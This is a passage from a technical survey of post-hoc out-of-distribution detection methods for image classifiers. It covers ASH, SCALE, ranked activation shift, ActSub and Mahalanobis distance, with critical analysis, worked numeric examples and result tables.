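Djurisic and colleagues write that all the ASH variants far outperform existing methods on CIFAR, but their figures support this only for ASH-S. On CIFAR-100, ASH-P was well behind DICE, and also behind ODIN and ReAct, which both had AUROCs of about 84.5%. ASH-B's lead over DICE in FPR95 was 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, which may be due to chance. Across the five networks Sun and Li trained for each dataset, DICE's FPR95 had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100.

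The averages also obscure a drop in performance on Places365. With the CIFAR-100 network, ASH-S raised the energy score's AUROC from 81.9% to 95.8% on SVHN and from 71.0% to 92.4% on Textures, but lowered it from 77.7% to 71.6% on Places365, below plain MSP's 74.3%. With the CIFAR-10 network, ASH-S lowered the AUROC on Places365 from 91.6% to 88.3%, slightly below MSP.

This is odd because ASH-S had an AUROC of 98.9% with the CIFAR-100 network on cropped images from LSUN, which also consists of scenes. Both datasets contain types of image that CIFAR-100 lacks, so the gap between 98.9% and 71.6% probably has more to do with the images' appearance than their subject matter.

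### Classification accuracy

ASH can change the classifier's predictions because it changes the features that the last layer receives. Accuracy drops little even when ASH removes most of the features, evidently because a few large ones determine most of the predictions. With ASH-S or ASH-P, the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet drops from 76.13% to 76.01% at p = 65 and to 74.98% at p = 90, and it falls to about 65% only when 99% of the features are removed.

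ASH-B's accuracy, by contrast, is poor at low values of p and highest between 80 and 90. This is because, with no pruning, ASH-B would set every feature to the same value, and all images would get nearly the same logits. At p = 65, the value used for the ImageNet results above, its accuracy is 74.12%.

Djurisic and colleagues present ASH as the best compromise between detection and accuracy. They contrast it with ReAct, which they describe as lowering accuracy from 76.13% to 73.75%. Sun and colleagues also reported 73.75% with ReAct, but they measured 75.08% for their unmodified ResNet-50, so ReAct lowered accuracy by 1.3 points in their tests. ASH-S lowers it by 1.2 points and ASH-B by 2.0, so ASH has little or no advantage over ReAct in preserving accuracy.

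The loss is also easy to avoid. A system can use the altered features to decide whether to accept an image and the original features to classify it, as Sun and colleagues point out for ReAct. With ASH after the averaging step, only the last layer has to run twice, which takes very little time compared with the rest of the network.

### Scaling and the softmax

ASH-P and ASH-S had the same accuracy at every pruning level. According to a footnote in the ASH paper, this is because scaling the features scales the logits, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. This is nearly right for the predicted class, but scaling the logits changes the probabilities.

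The logits are z = Wh + b. Multiplying the features h by a factor k gives k(Wh) + b, so the constants in b do not grow. If they are small enough to ignore, every logit grows by the same factor and the largest stays the largest, but otherwise the predicted class can change. For example, suppose the features contribute 1.0 to one class and 1.1 to another, and the constants are 0.2 and 0. The first class leads by 1.2 to 1.1, but with a factor of 3.8, the second leads by 4.18 to 4.0. Such reversals must be rare in the ResNet-50, since its measured accuracy did not change.

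The softmax probabilities do change, even when b is zero, because multiplying the logits by k is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/k. Logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 give an MSP of 50.6%, and multiplying them by 3.8 raises it to 85.3%.

Djurisic and colleagues tested ASH with MSP by computing MSP from the new logits. On ImageNet, ASH-B at p = 65 raised AUROC from 82.82% to 90.90% and lowered FPR95 from 64.76% to 37.86%, so a large part of the benefit there does not depend on the energy score. The combination hardly helped on CIFAR, where AUROC rose from 92.5% to 92.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 74.5% to 75.0% for CIFAR-100, even though they picked a different variant or value of p for each dataset.

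They give no results for MSP with ASH-S. The ASH-S scaling factor is always at least 2.7 and can be far larger, so it would push many MSPs so close to 1 that a computer would round them to exactly 1 and could no longer rank them.

ASH also raised ODIN's AUROC on ImageNet from 87.6% to 93.3%. Adding ASH to ReAct raised AUROC from 93.0% to 94.3%, still below the 95.1% of ASH-S alone.

### Random values, thresholds and layers

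ASH-B replaces all the kept features with a single value, which raises the question of how much their sizes matter. Djurisic and colleagues also tested ASH-RAND, which replaces each kept feature with a random number between 0 and 10. At p = 65, ASH-RAND had an AUROC of 90.8% and an FPR95 of 45.4% on ImageNet, much better than the energy score. It still classified 72.2% of the ID images correctly.

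At a given p, ASH-RAND keeps the same number of features for every image and gives them random values from the same range. The total after shaping is therefore about the same for every image, so the energy score can only reflect which features remain and how well they match the weights of some class. Which features remain seems to indicate a good deal about whether an image is ID. ASH-RAND did worse as pruning increased, and at p = 90 its FPR95 of 59.4% was slightly worse than the energy score's.

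Djurisic and colleagues suggest that large networks compute more features than they need, and that pruning removes the excess. They present this as a conjecture and published an open call for better explanations with the paper.

A second experiment compared ASH's usual local threshold, taken from each image's own features, with a global threshold, computed once from the training data and applied to all images. For ASH-S at p = 90, the local threshold gave an FPR95 of 22.8% and the global one gave 54.7%, barely better than the energy score without shaping.

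A likely reason is that a global threshold partly reverses the effect of the scale factor. An image with small features has few above a fixed threshold, so s2 is small, s1/s2 is large, and the image gets a large boost. Unfamiliar images often have small features, so they would get this boost. With a local threshold, the overall size of the features doesn't affect the factor. At p = 99, the global threshold had the higher AUROC for both ASH-S and ASH-B, although Djurisic and colleagues write that local thresholds always work better.

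ASH's placement also makes a large difference. A ResNet-50 has four main blocks of layers before the averaging step, and the third experiment moved ASH to the end of each.

| Position and version, at p = 90 | AUROC | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the averaging step, ASH-S | 95.12% | 22.80% | 74.98% |
| End of the fourth block, ASH-S | 92.11% | 34.69% | 75.83% |
| End of the third block, ASH-P | 85.83% | 63.38% | 75.36% |
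| End of the third block, ASH-S | 41.39% | 98.51% | 5.21% |
| End of the second block, ASH-P | 81.45% | 70.45% | 62.78% |
| End of the first block, ASH-P | 59.46% | 93.55% | 28.57% |

Pruning at the end of the third block did almost no harm to the classifier, but scaling there destroyed it. After the averaging step, only a linear layer remains, so scaling the features has a simple effect on the logits. After the third block, the activations still pass through many layers that were trained on values of a normal size. These activations can also be negative, in which case s1 can be smaller than s2 and the scaling factor no longer has the limits described above.

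### Copied baselines

Djurisic and colleagues took most of the competing results in their main tables from earlier papers instead of running the methods themselves. The ImageNet figures for MSP, energy, ODIN and ReAct come from Sun and colleagues, while the ResNet-50 figures for DICE and all the competing results on CIFAR come from Sun and Li. This is common practice and saves a lot of computing, but it means that small differences in the network or the image processing can affect the comparison.

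In other experiments, they computed MSP and energy themselves on ImageNet and got AUROCs of 82.8% and 87.1%, each about 0.9 points higher than the copied figures. That difference is small next to ASH's gain of 8 or 9 points over energy, but it is about half of ASH's lead over DICE with ReAct. For ReAct on CIFAR-100, they measured an FPR95 of 69.9% and report that they could not reproduce the copied figure of 62.3%.

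The tables also allow little comparison between ASH and feature-space detectors, because they include only one. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class, taking the features' spread into account. Its copied AUROC on ImageNet is 55.5%, close to chance. In an appendix, Djurisic and colleagues added ASH to a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an image by its distance to similar training images. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ASH-S at p = 80 raised the average AUROC only from 94.7% to 94.9%. ASH-B raised it to 95.9% at p = 40 but lowered it to 93.3% at p = 65. This test measures the effect of adding ASH to such a detector, so it doesn't show which of the two is better.

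### The choice of p

ASH needs no training data to compute a score, but the user has to choose p. Sun and colleagues, and later Sun and Li, chose their settings using images of random noise in place of OOD data. Djurisic and colleagues list a value of p for each variant and dataset, and call these the best-performing versions. The values are 60 for ASH-P, 65 for ASH-B and 90 for ASH-S on ImageNet, and range from 80 to 95 on the two CIFAR datasets. They do not describe any validation data. If they chose p by comparing results on the test datasets, the published results are somewhat too favourable.

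On the ResNet-50, this can't explain much of the gain. The FPR95 of both main variants changes slowly around the chosen values:

| p | ASH-S | ASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 31.64% | 22.39% |
| 80 | 26.59% | 24.04% |
| 90 | 22.80% | 27.58% |
| 95 | 25.97% | 32.64% |
| 99 | 40.49% | 45.43% |

ASH-S did better than DICE combined with ReAct when it pruned 80, 90 or 95 percent of activations. ASH-B did slightly better at 70 percent than at the published value of 65, which suggests that the search for the best value was not very thorough.

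The choice of variant and p matters more on a new architecture. Djurisic and colleagues also tested two other ImageNet classifiers, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, an older network without shortcut connections between layers. On DenseNet-121, ASH-B at p = 65 had an AUROC of 87.4%, slightly below the energy score's 87.7%, but at p = 90 it reached 93.3%, the best result on that network. On VGG-16, ASH-B at p = 65 had an FPR95 of 32.2%, while ASH-S at p = 90 had 52.1%, hardly better than the energy score's 54.3%. Either of the two settings that did best on the ImageNet ResNet-50 would therefore have given almost no benefit on one of these networks.

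Choosing p with OOD images is also difficult because nobody knows in advance what the OOD inputs will look like. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several recent detectors on different OOD datasets and found that the choice of dataset could change the detectors' ranking. They propose training new networks with some classes left out, then using those classes as OOD data for tuning. This needs no outside images, but it requires the retraining that post-hoc methods avoid.

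Later shaping methods set the percentile p in different ways. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a method that computes a scale factor from the features but applies it to the logits. It recommends basing the factor on the top 5% of features, which worked best on all five architectures tested. Regmi (2025) criticises ASH and its successors for using the same percentile for every image, and proposes adjusting it according to how likely each image seems to be OOD.

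### Missing networks and OOD data

The ASH experiments use only convolutional networks, which build their features from small filters applied across the image. They do not test vision transformers, which were already widely used by 2022 and can produce negative penultimate features. Each result also comes from a single trained network, so the experiments do not show how much the results would vary if the same architecture were trained again or with a different recipe.

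The ImageNet tests contain no near-OOD dataset. Textures and scenes differ from most ImageNet photographs in appearance as well as in class, and the iNaturalist images are all of plants. The only test on closely related classes uses CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. Djurisic and colleagues report that ASH-S still improves detection here but slightly lowers accuracy. However, they compare it only with MSP and the energy score.

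## Why scaling matters more than pruning, and where shaping breaks

Djurisic and colleagues published ASH without a tested explanation of why it works. Xu, Chen and colleagues offered one a year later in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*. They argue that ASH-S works because of its scale factor and that pruning hurts its performance. Their method, SCALE, applies the same factor without pruning.

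### Flat and peaked features

The scale factor in ASH-S is exp(r), where r = s1/s2 is the sum of an image's features divided by the sum of the features that pruning keeps. The ratio r is larger when the features are more even in size, so scaling helps if ID images tend to have more even features than OOD images.

Xu and colleagues derive this by assuming that an image's features, before the last ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They also assume that μ/σ is higher for ID images, because a trained network responds more strongly to images like those it was trained on.

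Suppose μ/σ is 1 for an ID image and 0 for an OOD image, and p is 85. About 84% of the ID image's features are positive, and its top 15% hold 35% of the total. Half of the OOD image's features are positive, and its top 15% hold 58%. So r is 2.83 for the ID image and 1.71 for the OOD image, which gives scale factors of about 16.9 and 5.5.

The published proof uses two approximations, one of which drops a term that is not small when μ/σ is near zero. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, because an exact calculation also gives a ratio r that rises with μ/σ, provided the features do follow such a curve and the pruning threshold is above zero.

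The evidence for the bell curve is weak. For a ResNet-50, a statistical test gave average p-values between 0.083 (iNaturalist) and 0.296 (ImageNet), which means only that the test did not reject the assumption for a typical image. The ratio r provides more direct evidence. Xu and colleagues measured it on ImageNet and iNaturalist images and found that the two sets of values were clearly separated.

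Xu and colleagues base their case against pruning on the same ratio. If ID images have flatter activations than OOD images, pruning removes a larger share of their total activation. Xu and colleagues assume that the logits fall in proportion, so the energy score drops more for ID images and the two groups overlap more. When they pruned without scaling, AUROC fell steadily as p increased. With scaling alone, it rose until p reached 85. ASH-S, which does both, was in between.

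### The SCALE algorithm

SCALE has one setting, p, and three steps:

1. Compute r = s1/s2 from the image's own features, as ASH-S does.
2. Multiply every feature by exp(r), including those below the threshold.
3. Send the result through the last layer and compute the energy score.

Xu and colleagues compared it with other detectors on the ImageNet datasets from *OpenOOD v1.5*, using a ResNet-50 and p = 85, a value they checked on separate validation data.

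| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| MSP with temperature scaling | 77.14% | 87.56% |
| Energy | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| Maximum logit | 76.46% | 89.58% |
| ASH-S | 79.63% | 96.47% |
| SCALE | 81.36% | 96.53% |

ASH-S had already achieved most of the improvement over energy. Dropping the pruning added 1.7 points on near-OOD data and almost nothing on far-OOD data. On the older test sets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures), SCALE lowered the average FPR95 from 22.8% with ASH-S to 20.1%, although ASH-S remained slightly better on Textures.

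By keeping all the features, SCALE also reversed part of ASH-S's odd drop on Places365. With the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, SCALE had an AUROC of 91.7%, matching the energy score, compared with 88.3% for ASH-S. With the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, SCALE had only 72.7%, still five points below the energy score.

SCALE is sensitive to p at the top of the range. Its near-OOD AUROC fell from 81.4% at p = 85 to 80.1% at 90 and 73.4% at 95, the last of which is worse than energy without shaping. Xu and colleagues link the decline to a quantity in their proof that they say falls when p is around 95. But that quantity, the height of the normal curve at the threshold divided by the area beyond it, rises with p throughout, so the theory doesn't predict the decline. They also suggest, more plausibly, that r becomes unreliable at p = 95 because only about 100 of the 2,048 features lie above the threshold.

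### A different temperature for each image

Multiplying the features by k is equivalent to using a temperature of 1/k, except that the constants in b are not scaled. SCALE multiplies the features by exp(r), so each image gets its own temperature, exp(−r), which is about 0.06 for the flat image above and 0.18 for the peaked one.

At such low temperatures, the logits are far apart and the largest exponential dominates the sum, so the energy score, which is the logarithm of that sum, is almost exactly the largest logit. SCALE's score is therefore close to exp(r) × z_max, where exp(r) measures flatness and z_max is the maximum logit.

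An ID image with logits of 6, 2 and 1 has an energy score of 6.0, and an OOD image with logits of 10, 2 and 1 has a score of 10.0, so the energy score wrongly ranks the OOD image as more in-distribution. If r is 2.83 for the ID image and 1.71 for the OOD image, SCALE multiplies their logits by 16.9 and 5.5, and the scores become about 101 and 55.

If SCALE used the same large factor for every image, it would rank images almost exactly as maximum logit does. Maximum logit is therefore the fair comparison, and SCALE beats it by 5 points on near-OOD data and 7 on far-OOD data. This lead must come from the differences in r between images. Xu and colleagues instead compare SCALE with ordinary temperature scaling, which uses one temperature for all images and also uses a different score, MSP.

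*Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* applies the temperature interpretation by multiplying the logits directly. The factor also scales the constants in b, so the predicted class cannot change.

### Conflicting results on pruning

The claim that pruning hurts conflicts with the ASH experiments, in which ASH-P raised the energy score's AUROC on ImageNet from 86.2% to 89.0%. Two later papers also found that pruning helps. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports an average of 85.4% for ASH-P and 84.0% for energy on the OpenOOD datasets with a ResNet-50. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on eight OOD datasets, from 81.0% to 83.0% with a ResNet-50 and from 82.8% to 83.8% with a MobileNetV2.

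The architecture can't explain the disagreement, since all four papers tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The amount of pruning may explain some of it. Djurisic and colleagues chose p = 60 for ASH-P, and Guglielmo and Masana tuned p on validation data, while in the SCALE paper the damage grew with p. The effect of pruning also depends on the OOD data. In Guglielmo and Masana's results, pruning lowered AUROC from 72.1% to 71.9% on SSB-hard but raised it on the other four datasets, by nearly 3 points on Textures. Even so, the SCALE paper found a steady decline from the lowest levels of pruning, which is hard to reconcile with the gains in the other three papers.

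The argument against pruning is probably weakest where it moves from activations to logits. A small feature raises the winning class's logit only if its weight for that class is positive. If the small features have a mix of positive and negative weights, removing them can eliminate a large share of the total activation while barely changing the logit, so pruning may mainly remove noise.

Mondal and colleagues arrive at a different condition. They look for the function of a single feature that best separates ID from OOD values while discarding information that doesn't help tell them apart. When they assume that OOD features have heavier tails (more frequent extreme values) than ID features, the best function sets small values to zero, as ASH does. When both follow bell curves of equal width, it generally leaves small values in place. So a peaked OOD distribution favours pruning in this theory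 but counts against it in the SCALE paper. Neither theory fully covers ASH. Mondal and colleagues treat each feature separately and acknowledge that ASH, which depends on the whole set of features, falls outside their framework.

### When OOD images are the flatter ones

SCALE depends on ID images having a higher μ/σ than OOD images. Guglielmo and Masana checked this condition in the four main OpenOOD setups and found that it failed in three. Negative features do not explain the failures, because all four networks end in a ReLU.

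| ID dataset and network | Energy | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 89.47% | 82.90% | 85.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 80.34% | 81.52% | 81.29% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 88.02% | 90.51% | 90.29% |
| ImageNet-1k, ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 85.44% | 89.68% | 90.42% |

The figures are average AUROCs over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k. Scaling failed most clearly on CIFAR-10, where it lowered AUROC by 5 to 7 points. On that dataset, the largest features of OOD images were smaller than those of ID images, and their smallest features were larger. The OOD features were therefore flatter, so scaling boosted them more. On ImageNet-1k the pattern was reversed.

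The network seems to matter more than the dataset. Xu and colleagues also tested SCALE on CIFAR-10 with some of the same OOD datasets, but used a DenseNet-101. On the DenseNet, SCALE raised the energy score's AUROC from 94.0% to 98.7% on SVHN and from 86.4% to 95.0% on Textures. On the ResNet-18, it lowered AUROC from 91.8% to 84.9% on SVHN and from 89.5% to 83.9% on Textures.

However, μ/σ does not reliably predict whether scaling will work. SCALE still beat both energy and ASH-P on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, where the condition failed. This may be because Guglielmo and Masana tuned p for each method. They found that OOD images were flatter at most of the percentiles, so scaling could still help at some value of p.

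### Negative features

So far, every feature has been zero or positive, but many newer networks do not end in a ReLU. ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, and vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches, can both produce negative penultimate features. Guglielmo and Masana list ten leading ImageNet models, eight of which can produce negative features.

The ratio r then loses its meaning. Here are four invented images with five features each, at p = 60, so s2 is the sum of the two largest features.

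| Features | s1 | s2 | r | Scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 3.32 |
| 3, 2, 1, −2, −3 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.22 |
| 3, 2, 1, −2, −4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3, 2, 1, −3, −5 | −2 | 5 | −0.4 | 0.67 |

The three largest features are the same in every row. With a ReLU, r could not fall below 1, so the scale factor could not fall below 2.7. Without one, positive and negative features cancel, so s1 can be anywhere around zero, and the last image's logits shrink instead of growing. A low factor no longer shows that an image is peaked, because strong negative features can also lower it.

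The problem gets worse when s2 is close to zero. For features of 0.2, −0.1, −1, −2 and −3, s1 is −5.9 and s2 is 0.1, so r is −59 and the factor is practically zero. If the first two features are 0.1 and −0.2 instead, s2 is −0.1, r is 61 and the factor is larger than 10²⁶. An s2 this close to zero is unlikely in a real network, because the top 15% of several hundred features should have a clearly positive sum.

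More likely, s1 is near zero and the factor is near 1, which would make SCALE roughly the same as the energy score. Guglielmo and Masana's results on a ViT-B/16, a standard mid-sized vision transformer, fit this, with an AUROC of 68.6% for SCALE and 72.4% for the energy score. SCALE did much worse on an EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, with 59.1% against the energy score's 76.8%.

One fix is to set negative features to zero before computing r. All four images in the table then get the same factor, 3.32. According to *AdaSCALE* (2025), the logit-scaling method already works this way. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that removing negative features from the calculation improves performance, but proposes a factor that uses them instead.

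### ASH-P on vision transformers

ASH's results on vision transformers are far worse than SCALE's, and the scale factor can't be the main cause, because ASH-P doesn't have one. Mondal and colleagues tested two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16. These are the average AUROCs over eight OOD datasets:

| Detector | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.40% | 78.40% |
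| Energy | 67.65% | 70.11% |
| ReAct | 76.86% | 81.07% |
| ASH-P | 21.17% | 20.27% |
| ASH-B | 46.68% | 38.95% |
| ASH-S | 18.52% | 18.61% |

ASH-P accepted more than 99% of OOD images at the FPR95 threshold on both networks. An AUROC of 21% is far below chance, so OOD images usually scored higher than ID images. Guglielmo and Masana found that ASH-P had an AUROC of 22.3% on a ViT-B/16 and 16.9% on ConvNeXt-B.

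Pruning the lowest features after a ReLU changes little, because they are zero or close to it. In a transformer, features can be negative, and the lowest ones are strongly negative, so they can affect the logits as much as the strongly positive ones. For example, if the features are 3, 2, 1, −2 and −4, a class with weights of 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1 has a logit of 11, and a class with weights of 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 has a logit of −1. If only the top two features remain, both logits are 5, and the classifier can no longer tell the classes apart.

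*CORE* (2026) gives a related explanation. ASH relies on sparse features, which ReLU networks produce. Layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step in transformers, leaves activity spread over all the features, so pruning removes information that the classifier needs.

The results for other shaping methods also point to pruning as the cause. VRA-P, which sets small features to zero and caps large ones, had AUROCs of 35.7% and 16.7% on the two transformers. ReAct, which only caps large features, outperformed the energy score on both. A function that Mondal and colleagues designed from their theory and tuned for each network reached 81.1% and 83.9%, so a transformer's features can be shaped one at a time without this collapse.

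The problem also occurs outside transformers. On an MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor attention layers, ASH-P lowered the energy score's AUROC from 82.8% to 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.3% to 65.3% on CIFAR-100.

None of these explanations accounts for the reversed order. Losing information should push AUROC towards 50%, not 20%. Reversing the sign of ASH-P's score would give a respectable detector on these two transformers, but someone without OOD data could not know to do this.

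### Ranked activation shift

Guglielmo and Masana's remedy, ranked activation shift (RAS), uses neither the ratio nor the pruning. It sorts the features of each training image from largest to smallest, then averages them across images at each rank to get a reference list. For a new image, RAS replaces the largest feature with the first value on the list, the second-largest with the second, and so on. It then computes the energy score from the new features.

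For example, if the reference list is 3, 1, 0 and −2, an image with features −4, 6, 0.5 and 2 gets the values −2, 3, 0 and 1. Every image ends up with the same values in a different order. The features' overall size and flatness no longer affect the score, which depends only on which features are large and how well they match the weights of some class. The results for ASH-RAND, the random-value version of ASH, had already shown that this order carries a good deal of information.

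RAS has no percentile to choose. It needs ID images to build the list, but not their labels, and a small number of images is enough to improve on the energy score. Images held out of training work nearly as well as training images. Using a separate list for each class did not improve the results on ImageNet. With RAS, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 76.17% to 76.04%, and the ViT-B/16's did not change.

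Guglielmo and Masana also compared RAS with *AdaSCALE*, Regmi's method for choosing p separately for each image. It rests on the observation that a tiny change to the pixels shifts the largest features of OOD images more than those of ID images. AdaSCALE measures this shift and uses it to set p, so that stable images get a larger scale factor. The cost is a backward pass through the network for every image. These are average AUROCs on the OpenOOD datasets, with AdaSCALE-A, one of its two variants:

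| ID dataset and network | Energy | ReAct | SCALE | AdaSCALE-A | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 89.31% | 85.18% | 86.70% | 90.24% |
| ImageNet-1k, ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 87.15% | 90.42% | 91.62% | 86.55% |
| ImageNet-1k, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76% | 84.27% | 59.05% | 84.62% | 83.78% |
| ImageNet-1k, ConvNeXt-B | 59.36% | 80.85% | 65.22% | 85.79% | 84.86% |
| ImageNet-1k, ViT-B/16 | 72.35% | 79.12% | 68.64% | 82.43% | 81.48% |

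RAS never did much worse than the energy score, and it did much better on the two networks with strongly negative features, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16. On the ResNet-50, where SCALE's condition holds, RAS was about 4 points worse than SCALE. Guglielmo and Masana write that RAS beat every other method in all the other setups of their main comparison. This is true for FPR95, but ReAct had a slightly higher AUROC than RAS on EfficientNet-B0, as did ASH-S and SCALE on ImageNet-200.

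AdaSCALE's results show that scaling can work on a transformer. But AdaSCALE shares SCALE's weakness on CIFAR-10, where AdaSCALE-A was 3 points below the energy score and the other variant was 12 points below. *DAVIS* (2026) also found AdaSCALE weak on CIFAR-10, where it had an FPR95 of 40.0% with a DenseNet-101, against 15.0% for the paper's own method combined with DICE. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, AdaSCALE was 4.5 points better. In *Catalyst* (2026), another scaling method clearly beat AdaSCALE on CIFAR-100 and roughly tied with it on ImageNet.

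Guglielmo and Masana used RAS to test the idea behind ReAct, that OOD images are hard to detect because some of their features are too high. One version only lowered features above the reference list, and another only raised features below it. Both improved average AUROC in all four main setups. On ImageNet-1k, lowering added 2.0 points, raising added 2.2 and the full method added 2.9.

The improvement came mostly from less variable scores. On ImageNet-1k, RAS barely changed the average energy scores, but the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 3.1 for ID images and from 2.5 to 1.9 for OOD images, so the two groups overlapped less. Unusually high features therefore don't fully explain the improvement.

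### Directions that matter to the classifier

Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked which part of the features a detector should shape. They used a singular value decomposition of the last layer's weight matrix W to find perpendicular directions in feature space, ordered by how strongly a change along each one affects the logits. They called the component of the feature vector h along the first k directions the decisive part, and the rest the insignificant part. They chose k so that the two parts had about the same average length on the training images.

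In a ResNet-50, the insignificant part includes the 1,048 directions that have no effect on any logit. It also includes directions with a weak effect, such as one that shifts all the logits by nearly the same amount and so hardly changes the probabilities.

Their method, ActSub, computes one score from each part. It applies a shaping method such as SCALE to the decisive part and takes the energy score. For the insignificant part, it measures the angle between the new image's vector and the most similar ones from a random tenth of the training images. It then multiplies the two scores, after raising the second to a power chosen on validation data. On the OpenOOD ImageNet datasets with a ResNet-50, the AUROCs were:

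| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE on all features | 81.36% | 96.53% |
| SCALE on the decisive part | 84.90% | 93.58% |
| Similarity of all features | 71.75% | 87.77% |
| Similarity of the decisive part | 70.18% | 76.34% |
| Similarity of the insignificant part | 67.51% | 92.74% |
| ActSub, both parts combined | 84.24% | 96.96% |

The decisive part works better for near-OOD images, while the insignificant part works better for far-OOD images. This makes some sense because a new class that resembles the known ones differs from them, if at all, in the kinds of features the classifier uses, while a texture or an unfamiliar scene can also differ in features the classifier doesn't use.

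Zöngür and colleagues attribute the near-OOD gain to interference. Two images can have the same logits but different insignificant parts, so a shaping method may prune or scale them differently for no good reason. Their comparison gives this explanation only limited support. When they removed only the directions with no effect on the logits, SCALE's near-OOD AUROC rose from 81.4% to just 81.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from also removing directions with a weak effect, which changes the logits.

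The insignificant part's far-OOD advantage may also hold on fewer datasets than the averages suggest. On a MobileNetV2, its similarity score had an AUROC of 96.4% on Textures, but only 70.4% on iNaturalist, 73.1% on SUN and 64.8% on Places. By contrast, shaping the decisive part did better than SCALE on iNaturalist, SUN and Places, but worse on Textures, where it scored 92.6% against SCALE's 96.7%.

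## Detectors that measure distance in feature space

ActSub computes one of its two scores by comparing an image's features with those of training images. Other detectors use only this comparison or combine it with the logits differently. The comparison can reveal differences between images that do not affect the logits.

### A change that leaves every logit the same

The logits are z = Wh + b. If a vector d satisfies Wd = 0, then W(h + d) + b = Wh + b, so adding d to the features changes no logit. All such vectors form the null space of W.

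Suppose a classifier has two classes (A and B), three features, and constants b of zero. Its weights are (1, 0, 1) for class A and (0, 1, 1) for class B. The vector (1, 1, −1) is in the null space because its dot product with each row of weights is 1 − 1 = 0. Training images of class A have features close to (3, 0, 2), and those of class B have features close to (0, 3, 2). An OOD image has features (5, 2, 0), which is (3, 0, 2) plus twice the null-space vector.

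| | Typical class A image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 3, 0, 2 | 5, 2, 0 |
| Logits | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
| MSP | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Maximum logit | 5 | 5 |
| Energy score | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| Distance from the mean of class A | 0 | 3.46 |

No score computed from these logits can separate the two images, but the distance separates them easily. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that exploited this weakness by heavily altering real images while confining the change in their features to the null space. The altered images looked like no known class, but the classifier's confidence stayed high.

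The null-space argument does not apply to every network. A ViT-B/16 has 768 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the null space of its W may contain only the zero vector. A feature-space distance can still help, because MSP and energy reduce the logits to one number without comparing the image's features with those of the training images.

### Mahalanobis distance

Whether 3.46 is a large distance depends on how much ordinary class A images vary, and in which directions. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into a detector for trained classifiers. On the penultimate features, it works as follows:

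1. For each class c, average the features of its training images to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from every training image's features the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all these differences. All classes share this matrix.
3. For a new image, compute the squared distance d_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) to every class mean.
4. Use the smallest of these distances, with a minus sign, as the score.

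In the three-feature example, suppose the features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.2. An image at (5, 0, 2) is 2 units from the mean of class A, and its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4. An image at (3, 0, 1) is only 1 unit away, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 25, because it differs from the mean in the third feature, which hardly ever varies by that much. The OOD image at (5, 2, 0) has a squared distance of 108.

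Lee and colleagues justify the method by assuming that the features of each class follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, with the same covariance for all classes. Expanding the squared distance shows how this relates to the logits:

−½d_c² = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½hᵀΣ⁻¹h.

The first two terms are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a logit. The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The Mahalanobis distance keeps this term, so it retains some information about how unusual the features are for any class.

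If the features of each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, they lead to a softmax classifier, but the converse does not hold. Lee and colleagues write only that trained features "might" have this distribution.

Lee and colleagues' full detector also changed the pixels slightly, as ODIN does, and combined distances from several layers of the network. According to *Igeood* (2022), a logistic regression set each layer's weight using a mixture of ID and OOD validation images. Lee and colleagues report that tuning without OOD images worked nearly as well.

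On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as OOD data, the plain distance on the last features had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP and 96.7% for ODIN. With the additions, the full detector reached 99.1%.

### Subtracting a background distance

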